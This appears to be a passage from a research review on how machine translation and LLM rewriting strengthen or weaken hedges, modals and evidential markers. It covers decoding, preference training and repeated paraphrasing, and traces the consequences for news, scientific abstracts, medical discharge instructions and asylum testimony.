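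Beam search may keep or drop a hedge depending on how often human translators do. Luo and colleagues found that translations produced with beam search follow the source structure more often than human translations do. In French, 44.7% of the machine's word patterns matched the English structure, compared with 37.9% of the human translators'. The effect was strongest for structures that human translators had kept about half the time in the training data. If translators keep a hedge 55% of the time, a system that searches for the most likely wording may keep it almost always, but if they keep it 45% of the time, the system may almost always drop it. Decoding would then exaggerate the shifts in the training translations instead of creating new ones.

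Loock examined 40 British newspaper articles that DeepL and eTranslation had translated into French. Of the 256 English adverbs ending in "-ly", DeepL left out nine (3.5%) and eTranslation 25 (about 10%). In one sentence, DeepL translated "will hopefully help change our attitudes" as *va nous aider* ("will help us"), which turns a hope into a prediction. eTranslation began the same sentence with *Il est à espérer que* ("It is to be hoped that") and kept the uncertainty.

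These percentages cover all "-ly" adverbs, most of which have nothing to do with certainty. A lost "hopefully" is not part of a general shortage of adverbs in either system's translations. In the full collection of articles, French adverbs in *-ment* occurred 8,148 times per million words in DeepL's translations and 7,704 in eTranslation's, compared with 6,979 in articles written in French.

The only direct evidence on how decoding affects certainty comes from rewriting rather than translation. Belem and colleagues repeated their experiment with greedy decoding, in which the program always picks the most likely next token. Distortion rose by 9% to 20%, depending on the model, and most of the additional changes made claims stronger. This fits the idea that the most likely wording is often the unhedged one. But the main experiment used random sampling and still found the bias, so avoiding greedy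 decoding does not remove it.

### Preference training that rewards confident text

If people prefer confident answers, LLMs should hedge less after training on human preferences than before it, and neural translation systems without that training should show no comparable bias.

Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) found in *Relying on the Unreliable* that early GPT-3 and Llama 2 models used more hedges than boosters before preference training, while versions that had gone through it used more boosters than hedges.

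The researchers then tested a reward model, a program that guides training by predicting which answers people will prefer. They gave it questions about capital cities and answers with different openings. Plain answers scored 4.03 on average, answers with boosters 0.82 and answers with hedges −1.86. In the human choices used to train the reward model, hedges appeared in 5.02% of the rejected texts and 4.47% of the chosen ones. Boosters were also slightly more common in the rejected texts (2.95% compared with 2.72%). The annotators were thus biased against hedges but not in favour of boosters.

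On this account, a model is more likely to delete "probably" than to add "certainly". Deleting a hedge can by itself have a large effect on whether people rely on an answer. In one test, 25 people relied on plain answers such as "It's Nouakchott" nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on answers with a booster. When an answer contained a hedge, they looked it up about 90% of the time.

However, annotators may dislike hedges in answers to quiz questions, which show that the model is unsure, and still want a translation to keep hedges that show the author is unsure. Zhou and colleagues studied models from 2023 and earlier, and Belem and colleagues stress that such results don't establish what happens in rewriting. Llama 3.3 has had preference training, yet it weakened the certainty of radiology sentences more often than it strengthened it.

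Researchers could test this explanation on existing translations. For *Testing the Deliteralization Hypothesis in Human and Machine Translation*, Marmonier, Bawden and Sagot (2026) had several LLMs, including versions of Olmo 3 from before and after reinforcement learning, translate the same English texts into 54 languages and regional varieties, and released the data. Counting the claims that became stronger or weaker in each Olmo version's translations would show whether that training shifts certainty. The result would apply to preference training only to the extent that Olmo's reinforcement learning relied on people's preferences.

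### Weak knowledge of epistemic expressions

A model that can't distinguish "may" from "must" should sometimes overstate certainty and sometimes understate it. Larger models should make fewer of these errors, and subtle distinctions should cause more of them than obvious ones.

*Representations of Fact, Fiction and Forecast in Large Language Models* (Li, Vrazitulis and Schlangen, 2025) tested this with 150 short stories. In one, someone has hidden a toy in a red, green or blue box. If the toy is not in the red box, it "may" be in the blue one. If it is in neither the red nor the green box, it "has to" be in the blue one. Each story had one version for each answer, so a model that always chose the same verb would score 50%. The table also shows how often models got both versions right.

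| Model family | Small model, correct | Small model, both right | Larger model, correct | Larger model, both right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 | 51.2% | 2.4% | 82.3% | 64.7% |
| Qwen2.5 | 72.3% | 45.1% | 95.3% | 90.7% |
| Llama 3 | 55.1% | 11.8% | 79.6% | 59.1% |
| Llama 3.1 | 55.2% | 11.8% | 91.1% | 82.2% |

Three of the four small models did little better than guessing. All the model families were more accurate when the right answer was "must" or "has to" than when it was "may" or "might", so wrong answers tended to make claims too strong. These models are now old, and the task is harder than translation in one respect, because the model had to work out from the story which verb was justified, while a translator only has to understand the verb the author chose.

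Subtle distinctions seem to cause more trouble. Lee and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 whether Korean sentences expressed 10%, 50% or 90% certainty. Without context, it chose 50% for 89 of 100 sentences with the verb for "doubt" and 88 of 100 with the verb for "think". With a context that indicated how likely the event was, it distinguished the two verbs, accepting 10% for "doubt" in 99 cases and 90% for "think" in 90 cases. But it made almost no distinction between the four grammatical endings for "whether" after "wonder", although native speakers associate them with different degrees of commitment.

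Weak knowledge explains less of the shift in English rewriting, because larger models were not consistently much better. In the science news task, distortion fell from 74.8% with Claude Haiku 4.5 to 55.7% with the larger Claude Opus 4.7, but rose slightly from 44.3% with gpt-5.4-nano to 46.1% with the full GPT-5.4. On radiology paraphrases, the two Claude models were almost level, at 29.1% and 27.4%. Newer models have since replaced all of these.

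A model's beliefs about a claim don't seem to matter much either. Belem and colleagues asked the models whether they supported each scientific finding and found no meaningful relationship between that support and the direction or size of the shift, with a correlation of about −0.1. Terranova and colleagues cite research showing that the hedges in LLMs' answers often don't reflect how sure the models are.

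### Repeated rewriting and translation

A text may pass through an LLM several times, for example when one person translates it, another shortens it and a third translates the summary. Belem and colleagues had each model paraphrase its own output up to five times, and compared every version with the original. Claude Haiku 4.5 had raised the certainty of 20% of the radiology sentences after one paraphrase and 40% after five.

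If every pass independently raised 20% of the remaining sentences and no sentence ever returned to its original level, the share after five passes would be

1 − (1 − 0.20)⁵ = 1 − 0.328 = 67%.

The actual increase was much slower. Going from 20% to 40% in four more passes requires raising only about 7% of the remaining sentences each time.

The difference probably arises because some sentences are more likely to become more certain than others. If only half of the sentences can change, and each pass changes 40% of the ones in that half that have not changed yet, the first pass affects 20% of all sentences, as observed. The total after five passes is then 0.5 × (1 − 0.6⁵) = 46%, much closer to the real figure. Some sentences may also have become more certain and then less certain again, which would lower the total further.

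Decreases in certainty hardly accumulated in the radiology sentences, so the texts drifted toward greater certainty. In the scientific findings, most shifts in either direction happened on the first pass. Radiology sentences contain about three times as many epistemic markers per 100 words as the scientific findings (4.84 compared with 1.54), so they may have more left to lose on later passes. Belem and colleagues suggest this as a possible reason for the difference but did not test it.

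In *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (Mohamed, Geng and colleagues, 2025), two small LLMs, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, translated English texts into another language and back 100 times. A third LLM broke each version into separate facts and checked them against the original. This method measures factual drift, not changes in certainty.

In one chain of translations through Thai, Llama started with a news report about a lorry driver who was fined after his load of slabs fell off and wrecked a car worth £50,000. By the second round, the car was worth "up to £50,000", which is vaguer. After 100 rounds, the report was about a small car that had received $50,000 in compensation after colliding with a large rock. In the news texts, accuracy declined four to five times as fast through Thai as through French.

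Mohamed and colleagues found that less random decoding and stricter instructions helped preserve facts, while Belem and colleagues found that greedy decoding made the shift in certainty worse. Both results can be right, because the most likely next word after "The driver was fined" may well be the correct fact, while the most likely wording of "appears normal" may be "is normal". A setting that preserves names and numbers could therefore remove hedges.

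### Instructions, settings and retraining

Telling the model to preserve certainty partly reduces the shift. Belem and colleagues added three instructions to the science tasks, one after another: keep the meaning, add nothing unsupported, and keep the certainty of the original. Together, the instructions reduced distortion from 50.6% to 40.1% in paraphrases and from 64.3% to 41.9% in news rewrites, averaged over the five models.

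The explicit instruction about certainty did the most to correct the bias. The share of paraphrases with raised certainty fell from 26.7% to 24.6% after the first two instructions and to 19.4% after the third. Increases and decreases were then about equally common. That helps anyone reading hundreds of claims, but any single claim still has about a 40% chance of being stated with too much or too little certainty.

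Random sampling avoids the additional distortion of greedy decoding, but it can make a translation worse in other ways. When Marmonier and colleagues tested NLLB, a neural translation system, the larger version scored 6.9 with beam search and 13.3 with random sampling on an error scale from 0 to 25. Sampling may harm an LLM's translations less, but a user who wants to keep "reportedly" would do better to ask the model to keep it than to make every word choice more random.

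Asking an LLM to polish its own translation makes the text more natural. Li and colleagues found that this reduced the share of GPT-4's translations with substantial unnatural wording from 43% to 25%. Marmonier and colleagues found that LLMs translate less literally each time they revise their own work. Neither study measured certainty, and freer wording gives a model more chances to drop a hedge. When LLMs revised human translations, they tended to leave literal wording alone and change idiomatic wording. An LLM could therefore rewrite an idiomatic phrase that a human translator chose for a hedge with no direct equivalent.

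Retraining could address the causes more directly. Briakou and Carpuat labelled words that differed in meaning within their training pairs, then set the system to treat every word of a new text as having an exact equivalent. This recovered some of the lost quality, even though the labels contained many errors. Developers could label dropped and added hedges similarly, much as the tree-grafting system labelled modality. Belem and colleagues suggest training on rewrites that preserve certainty, or generating several versions and rejecting those that change it. They have not tested either idea on rewriting or translation.

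### A checking procedure for translators

The following procedure is a proposal, not a tested method:

1. Before translating, mark every epistemic marker in the source, including verb endings, and note which claim it applies to and whose claim it is.
2. Translate the whole text with an explicit instruction to preserve certainty and sources of information.
3. Compare each claim with its translation and decide whether it is stronger, weaker or about the same.
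4. Look for hedges and boosters in the translation that have no basis in the source.
5. After any further revision, compare the new version with the source again, not with the previous draft.

Suppose a system translates the invented French text *Le ministre aurait démissionné lundi. Il pourrait revenir au printemps, mais il n'a manifestement aucun soutien* as "The minister resigned on Monday. He will return in the spring, but he has no support."

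| Marker in the source | Translation | Effect | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| *aurait* (report) | resigned | A report becomes a fact | reportedly resigned |
| *pourrait* (possibility) | will return | A possibility becomes a prediction | could return |
| *manifestement* (booster) | has no support | Emphasis lost | clearly has no support |

A translator with little time should correct *aurait* and *pourrait* first. The loss of *manifestement* matters less, because participants in the quiz experiment relied on plain statements about as often as on boosted ones.

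An overall quality score cannot replace the comparison. In tests with *DEMETR* (2022), a collection of translations into English with deliberately introduced errors, even the best metrics did not reliably distinguish minor errors, such as a repeated word, from critical ones, such as a wrong number.

An LLM could do a first round of step 3. The closest existing test is Belem and colleagues' document-level judge, which also matches claims before comparing their certainty. On 160 English radiology examples with known changes, its decisions generally went in the right direction. A translator would need a version that works across two languages. Neither its answer nor a single colleague's should be final on small differences, because people agreed poorly when the two versions were meant to be equal, though they agreed well when someone had deliberately changed the certainty. A second reader is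 therefore most useful for claims that the first reader marks as only slightly stronger or weaker.

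## Consequences for news, science, medicine and law

Suppose a party official tells a Bulgarian news site that a minister has resigned, and the site writes *Ministărăt podal ostavka*, using a verb form that shows the information came from someone else. A machine translation system translates this as "The minister resigned". An English reader takes this as confirmed, and a blogger quotes it. Another Bulgarian site then translates the blog post using *podade ostavka*, the form for events the writer witnessed. An unconfirmed report now looks like first-hand knowledge, even though nobody lied.

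Researchers have measured parts of this chain separately, mostly on other kinds of text.

| Step | What researchers have measured | What is still conjecture |
|---|---|---|
| Translation removes the marker | GPT-4o strengthened about 15% of English trivia sentences in round trips | How often systems drop the Bulgarian form in news |
| Readers treat the claim as settled | People relied on plain AI quiz answers far more often than on hedged ones | Whether they read translated news the same way |
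| Others quote the claim | LLMs often strengthen research findings when rewriting them as news | How often people who quote a translation check the original |
| Someone translates it again | Increases in certainty build up when an LLM repeatedly paraphrases English radiology sentences | Whether they also build up over repeated translations |

These rates come from different tasks, so multiplying them would not show how many readers are misled. The misunderstanding can also be prevented at any step. For example, if the blogger writes "according to Bulgarian media", readers again know that the claim is second-hand.

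### The Bulgarian renarrative in news

Bulgarian linguists call the reportative form the renarrative. Writers who use it leave responsibility for the information with the source, according to *Automatic Detection of the Bulgarian Evidential Renarrative* (Temnikova, Margova and colleagues, 2025). Earlier research by Margova, a former international news editor, found that journalists use it mainly when they are unsure whether information is reliable and want to distance themselves from it, and in articles that independent fact-checkers have flagged as misleading.

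The renarrative itself indicates only that information is second-hand, and it expresses no doubt in the sentence about the neighbours' cat. In a newspaper, however, choosing it can suggest caution, because a journalist who has confirmed a story can use another form, such as the historical present.

The renarrative marker is easily lost, even when specialists translate. Temnikova and colleagues give a joke headline about the chemist Mendeleev as a typical example of the form. Its verb, *počinal*, is in the renarrative, but their English translation is "Mendeleev died after eating Bulgarian sausage!", which leaves the marker out. Their readers lose nothing because the article explains the form, but readers of a translated news page would have no such explanation.

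Sometimes it isn't clear whether a sentence contains a marker to translate. One Bulgarian tweet reported that three kindergarten teachers in Sofia had Covid-19 and added *hodili do Sărnica*. This can mean "they went to Sarnitsa" or "it was said that they went to Sarnitsa", because the renarrative looks the same as another past form when that form's auxiliary verb is left out.

### What fact-checkers could lose

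Temnikova and colleagues built what they describe as the first two automatic detectors of the renarrative. BGRenBERT is a neural network trained on labelled examples, while BGRenRules applies hand-written patterns to the output of a grammatical parser. Both detect whether a short text contains at least one of the most common third-person forms.

BGRenBERT was right on 98% of test texts from the dataset used to build it. However, ChatGPT had written about 70% of that dataset, and half of the texts contained the renarrative. The researchers then tried both detectors on headlines from two humorous websites and on tweets that linguists had labelled by hand. In the table, precision is the share of flagged texts that contained the renarrative, and recall is the share of texts containing the renarrative that the detector flagged.

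| | 5,230 headlines | 488 tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Texts containing the renarrative | 8.5% | 3.5% |
| BGRenBERT, precision | 71% | 29% |
| BGRenBERT, recall | 85% | 82% |
| BGRenRules, precision | 96% | 50% |
| BGRenRules, recall | 93% | 88% |

The low precision on tweets is largely due to how rare the form is there. BGRenBERT found 14 of the 17 tweets that contained it (82%) and wrongly flagged 34 of the other 471 (7.2%). If half of the tweets had contained the renarrative, the same error rates would have given a precision of

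0.824 / (0.824 + 0.072) = 92%.

BGRenBERT also made some avoidable mistakes. It flagged the noun *kapital* ("capital"), apparently because it ends in *-l*, like many renarrative verbs.

A fact-checker who translates Bulgarian articles into English before analysing them can't use either detector, since both need Bulgarian text in Cyrillic. The fact-checker may also blame the newspaper for a false claim that it only reported. The Bulgarian verb form shows that the claim came from someone else, but "The minister resigned" reads as the newspaper's own statement. In the other direction, a system that used the renarrative for all foreign news would make well-confirmed stories look like hearsay.

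The simplest precaution is to run the detector on the original article and attach the result to the translation. An editor would then know that something in the article is second-hand, but not which claim, because the detectors label whole texts. Temnikova and colleagues plan a version that locates the verb. They also warn that the renarrative alone is not enough evidence that a text is untrustworthy, and they have not yet established how much it helps identify false stories.

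### Translating whole scientific papers

About 98% of peer-reviewed articles are in English, the first language of about 7% of the world's population. In *Science Across Languages*, Kleidermacher and Zou (2026) cite these figures as a reason to translate papers with LLMs. They used GPT-4o to translate six papers, on subjects from cardiology to archaeology, into 28 languages.

To test the translations, GPT-4o wrote 50 multiple-choice questions about each English paper and then answered them using only the translation. It averaged 95.9%, compared with 97.3% using the English originals. Results were similar when Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered the questions.

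The quiz did not test hedges separately. The instructions asked for questions about the results, figures and tables. If a drug "may reduce" nausea in the original paper but "reduces" nausea in the translation, a question about which symptom the drug affects has the same answer in both versions.

The quiz can also miss much larger losses. In a second test, with 24 papers and ten languages, 22% of Llama 3.3's translations were missing an equation, table or formula, compared with fewer than 1% of GPT-4o's. Yet their average quiz scores were 94.7% and 95.5% respectively. Only Qwen 2.5, which left out such elements in 70% of its translations, scored clearly lower, at 86.6%. Because omissions this large can have so little effect on the score, the quiz is unlikely to detect a missing "may".

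Kleidermacher and Zou also asked 15 researchers to read translations of their own papers in their native languages. Fourteen reported few or no problems with how the translation conveyed the information. This is somewhat better evidence about certainty, since researchers know how strongly they meant to state their findings and might well have objected to a serious exaggeration. But the questions covered information, terminology, flow and tone, and many of the comments were about technical terms. One comment was that the Spanish translation used *brecha* for an energy "gap", though many Spanish-speaking scientists keep the English word.

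A few extra quiz questions could fill this gap in the evidence, such as whether the paper presents an effect as established, probable or possible.

### Research abstracts on the HAL archive

France's national research archive, HAL, held 4.5 million references in February 2026. About 1.7 million had an English abstract but no French one, and 582,000 had a French abstract but no English one. Tsolakis, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The MaTOS Pipeline for the Translation of Scientific Abstracts*, describe a system for filling these gaps, starting with computer science. It works in five steps:

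1. It downloads new abstracts and other details from HAL.
2. It checks the language and discards very short or incomplete abstracts.
3. EuroLLM-9B, an open-weight LLM, translates the abstract.
4. Software rejects translations that are in the wrong language, have an implausible length or receive a poor quality score from COMETKiwi.
5. The authors approve or correct the translation before HAL adds it to their publication.

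The automatic filters are unlikely to catch a lost hedge. Removing "may" from a 200-word abstract shortens it by half a percent, and in the round-trip study COMETKiwi scores had almost no relationship with changes in certainty. The authors are the best safeguard, provided they compare the translation with the original and don't just check that it reads well.

The published evaluation does not measure certainty either. Tsolakis and colleagues scored translations with COMETKiwi and GEMBA-MQM, then manually checked the errors GEMBA-MQM had marked in ten abstracts. The main error types were mistranslation, omission, grammar, punctuation, terminology and awkward style. A changed hedge could count as a mistranslation or an omission, but the results would not show it separately.

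GEMBA-MQM found fewer or less serious errors when the LLM translated a whole abstract at once. For English into French, the average penalty across all fields was 3.87 points, compared with 6.29 when the LLM translated sentence by sentence. Seeing the whole abstract might also help a model tell whether the authors are making a claim or reporting someone else's, though the researchers did not test this.

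The project intends to make the approved translations available to developers of machine translation. If an author overlooks a missing hedge, the mistake could become part of the training data for later systems. How often this will happen is unknown, but if it led to an overstated main claim in 1% of the 2.28 million abstracts, about 23,000 would be affected.

### A comparison with summaries

LLMs overstate science more clearly when they summarise it than when they translate it. In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee compared 4,900 summaries by ten LLMs with the original abstracts and articles. They looked for three changes that broaden a conclusion: dropping a quantity or restriction, putting a past result into the present tense, and turning a finding into a recommendation. For example, "the treatment helped 60% of participants"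 might become "the treatment helps patients".

On medical abstracts, ChatGPT-4o, DeepSeek and Llama 3.3 increased the share of texts with broad conclusions by 26 to 73 percentage points, depending on the model and the instructions. For Claude models, the change was much smaller, ranging from a fall of one point to a rise of 20. Asking the models for accuracy made broad conclusions more common overall.

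These rates are weak evidence about translation, because a summary has to leave things out, while a translation should keep every restriction. Scope also differs from certainty, since "may help some patients" and "may help patients" are equally hedged. The change of tense is the most relevant to translation. Chinese verbs have no tense, so a system translating from Chinese has to choose between "the drug reduced pain" and "the drug reduces pain".

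### Patient instructions

Studies of machine-translated medical texts show that errors can be dangerous, but they seldom show whether modal verbs or hedges caused the danger. *Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence vs Professionally Translated Discharge Instructions* (Martos, Fields and colleagues, 2025) examined 34 sets of instructions that Seattle Children's Hospital had given to families. Professional translators compared human translations with those from a Microsoft neural system, without knowing which was which. They divided the instructions into 148 sections and judged whether any errors could affect care.

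| Language | Sections with clinically important errors, machine | Sections with clinically important errors, professional |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 7% | 7% |
| Vietnamese | 41% | 14% |
| Simplified Chinese | 52% | 20% |
| Somali | 92% | 13% |

The errors included "changes in poetry" for "changes in sensation" and "test tube" for a feeding tube. One translation left out a whole sentence, containing "need to", that told the patient to take rescue medication. This error removed the instruction rather than changing its strength.

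Other studies also found more problems with vocabulary than with modality. Wu, Mackey and colleagues (2026) tested three systems on four sets of instructions in *Assessment of Artificial Intelligence-based Translation Tools for Emergency Department Discharge Instructions*. The translators' concerns about harm centred on abbreviations, medical terms and unclear explanations. Google Translate and Microsoft Copilot made potentially harmful errors, while ChatGPT-4 made none. The scoring had no separate category for modals.

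Taira, Kreger and colleagues (2021), in *A Pragmatic Assessment of Google Translate for Emergency Department Instructions*, had volunteers explain translated instructions in English. Google Translate kept the overall meaning in 82.5% of 400 cases, ranging from 94% in Spanish to 55% in Armenian. In one Armenian translation, permission to take ibuprofen became permission to take an "anti-tank missile". Any patient would notice that error, but would have no such warning if "You must stop taking the tablets" were translated as "You can stop taking the tablets".

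*An Interdisciplinary Approach to Human-Centered Machine Translation* (2025) summarises a study in which automatic quality estimation generally helped physicians decide when to rely on a translation but missed the most clinically severe errors. Some clinicians check a translation by translating it back into English, but an error in the second translation can hide one in the first.

### "Not required" or "not necessary"

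In January 2021, the Virginia Department of Health's website told English readers that the Covid-19 vaccine was "not required", meaning that nobody had to be vaccinated. According to KFF Health News' *Spanish Translation On Virginia Website Says Vaccine 'Not Necessary'*, Google Translate rendered this in Spanish as *la vacuna no es necesaria*, which can mean "the vaccine is not necessary". Health experts strongly recommended the vaccine at the time.

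The department's communications director defended the translation, telling the broadcaster 8News that many Spanish speakers understood it as intended, according to the website of WAVY, another television station. That may be true, since *necesaria* can also describe something a rule requires. But *no es obligatoria* ("is not mandatory") would have avoided the ambiguity. Translating the Spanish back into English might not have revealed the problem, because "not required" is a reasonable translation of *no es necesaria*.

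This documented case involves a small change in modal meaning on a public health website, but the change concerns obligation and need rather than certainty. The reports don't establish whether the change led anyone to decide against vaccination.

Similar ambiguities can matter in official letters about people's rights. In *A Two-Track Evaluation of LLM and NMT Translation for Regulated Pension Communication*, a study of translated Dutch pension letters, Radunovic (2026) warns that omitting a condition can change what readers believe they are entitled to. If a translation of "You may receive a pension if you apply by May" leaves out the condition, a reader could miss the deadline and lose money.

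### When a witness's "I heard" disappears

Officials often judge asylum seekers' credibility by having them tell their story several times and looking for inconsistencies. The interpreter is almost invisible in the official documents, according to an article on the research site Language on the Move. Shehadeh (2026) argues that an applicant can therefore give the same account at every hearing and still seem inconsistent because the interpreters changed.

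Evidentials could easily produce this result. Suppose a Turkish speaker learned from her sister that soldiers had come to their village. At both interviews she says *Askerler köye gelmiş*, using the ending *-miş* for indirect knowledge. This is translated first as "Soldiers came to the village" and then as "I heard that soldiers came to the village." To an official who reads only English, she seems to have changed her account from something she witnessed to a rumour.

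The first translation can also make her appear to contradict herself. If the official asks how many soldiers she saw, she will truthfully answer "none". Whether she saw the soldiers or only heard about them also affects the value of her evidence, since courts in many countries exclude hearsay or give it less weight than eyewitness testimony.

Published reports of machine translation errors in asylum cases describe mistakes that don't involve hedges or evidentials, but one case shows how much can depend on a small word. Techdirt's *How Refugee Applications Are Being Lost In (Machine) Translation* describes how a US court rejected an Afghan woman's claim because her written statement did not match her interviews. She had said that she went through an event alone, but a translation tool had changed "I" to "we".

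The Japan Times (2023) also mentions wrong time frames and names translated as months. According to the news site Context, a translator with Respond Crisis Translation estimated that machine translation had caused problems in 40% of the Afghan asylum cases he had worked on. This is one person's estimate, and people may contact the organisation because a translation has gone wrong, so it isn't an error rate for asylum applications in general.

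Keeping the applicant's original words would make such disputes easier to resolve. A second translator could check a recording or the original written statement for *gelmiş*, but could not tell from an English transcript alone whether the applicant had used it.

### Access and the risk of overstatement

Without machine translation, many readers would have no translation at all. Wu and colleagues cite a study in which only 8% of patients who preferred a language other than English received discharge instructions in that language. Professional translation commonly takes several days, according to Martos and colleagues, but a patient may leave hospital within the hour. *Multi-Method Validation of Large Language Model Medical Translation* (2026) notes that hospitals therefore often translate only some material, with particular gaps for less common languages.

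Without an official translation, people find other ways to read the text. In *Understanding language barriers within patient portals*, Spanish-speaking caregivers described using translation software or asking family members, including their children, to translate medical information. All 20 wanted the portal available in their own language. A child may leave out a word like "might" as easily as a machine does, and may also have to read upsetting news about a relative.

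Most hedged sentences in the round-trip study kept roughly the same strength, although the method could not show exactly how many. A French student deciding which English papers to read will usually benefit from translated abstracts even if a few sound more certain than the originals, because the student can still open a paper before citing it.

Overall accuracy matters less when someone has to act on a single sentence and cannot read the original. An asylum seeker gains little from a mostly accurate translation if the judge's decision depends on a sentence that is wrong. Systems also tend to be worst in languages with few professional translators, where readers need them most and errors are hardest to catch. Losing certainty can be as harmful as losing a hedge. If "will" becomes "may" in a flood warning, people could decide to stay at home.

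Section 1557 of the US Affordable Care Act requires a qualified person to review machine translations when accuracy is essential or when the text is critical to a patient's rights. The reviewer will catch changes in certainty only if they compare each claim with the original.

Giving readers the original alongside the translation can help, although a good translation does not guarantee understanding. In *Translation approaches to support systemic anti-cancer therapy consent*, machine translations of cancer booklets into Bengali had more critical errors than professional ones. But across both kinds of translation, only 16% of participants correctly understood the aim of the treatment. In a separate part of the study, people who received a bilingual consent form understood this significantly better and felt more confident. A bilingual form also lets a relative or nurse who knows both languages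 notice if "may" has become "will" before the patient signs.
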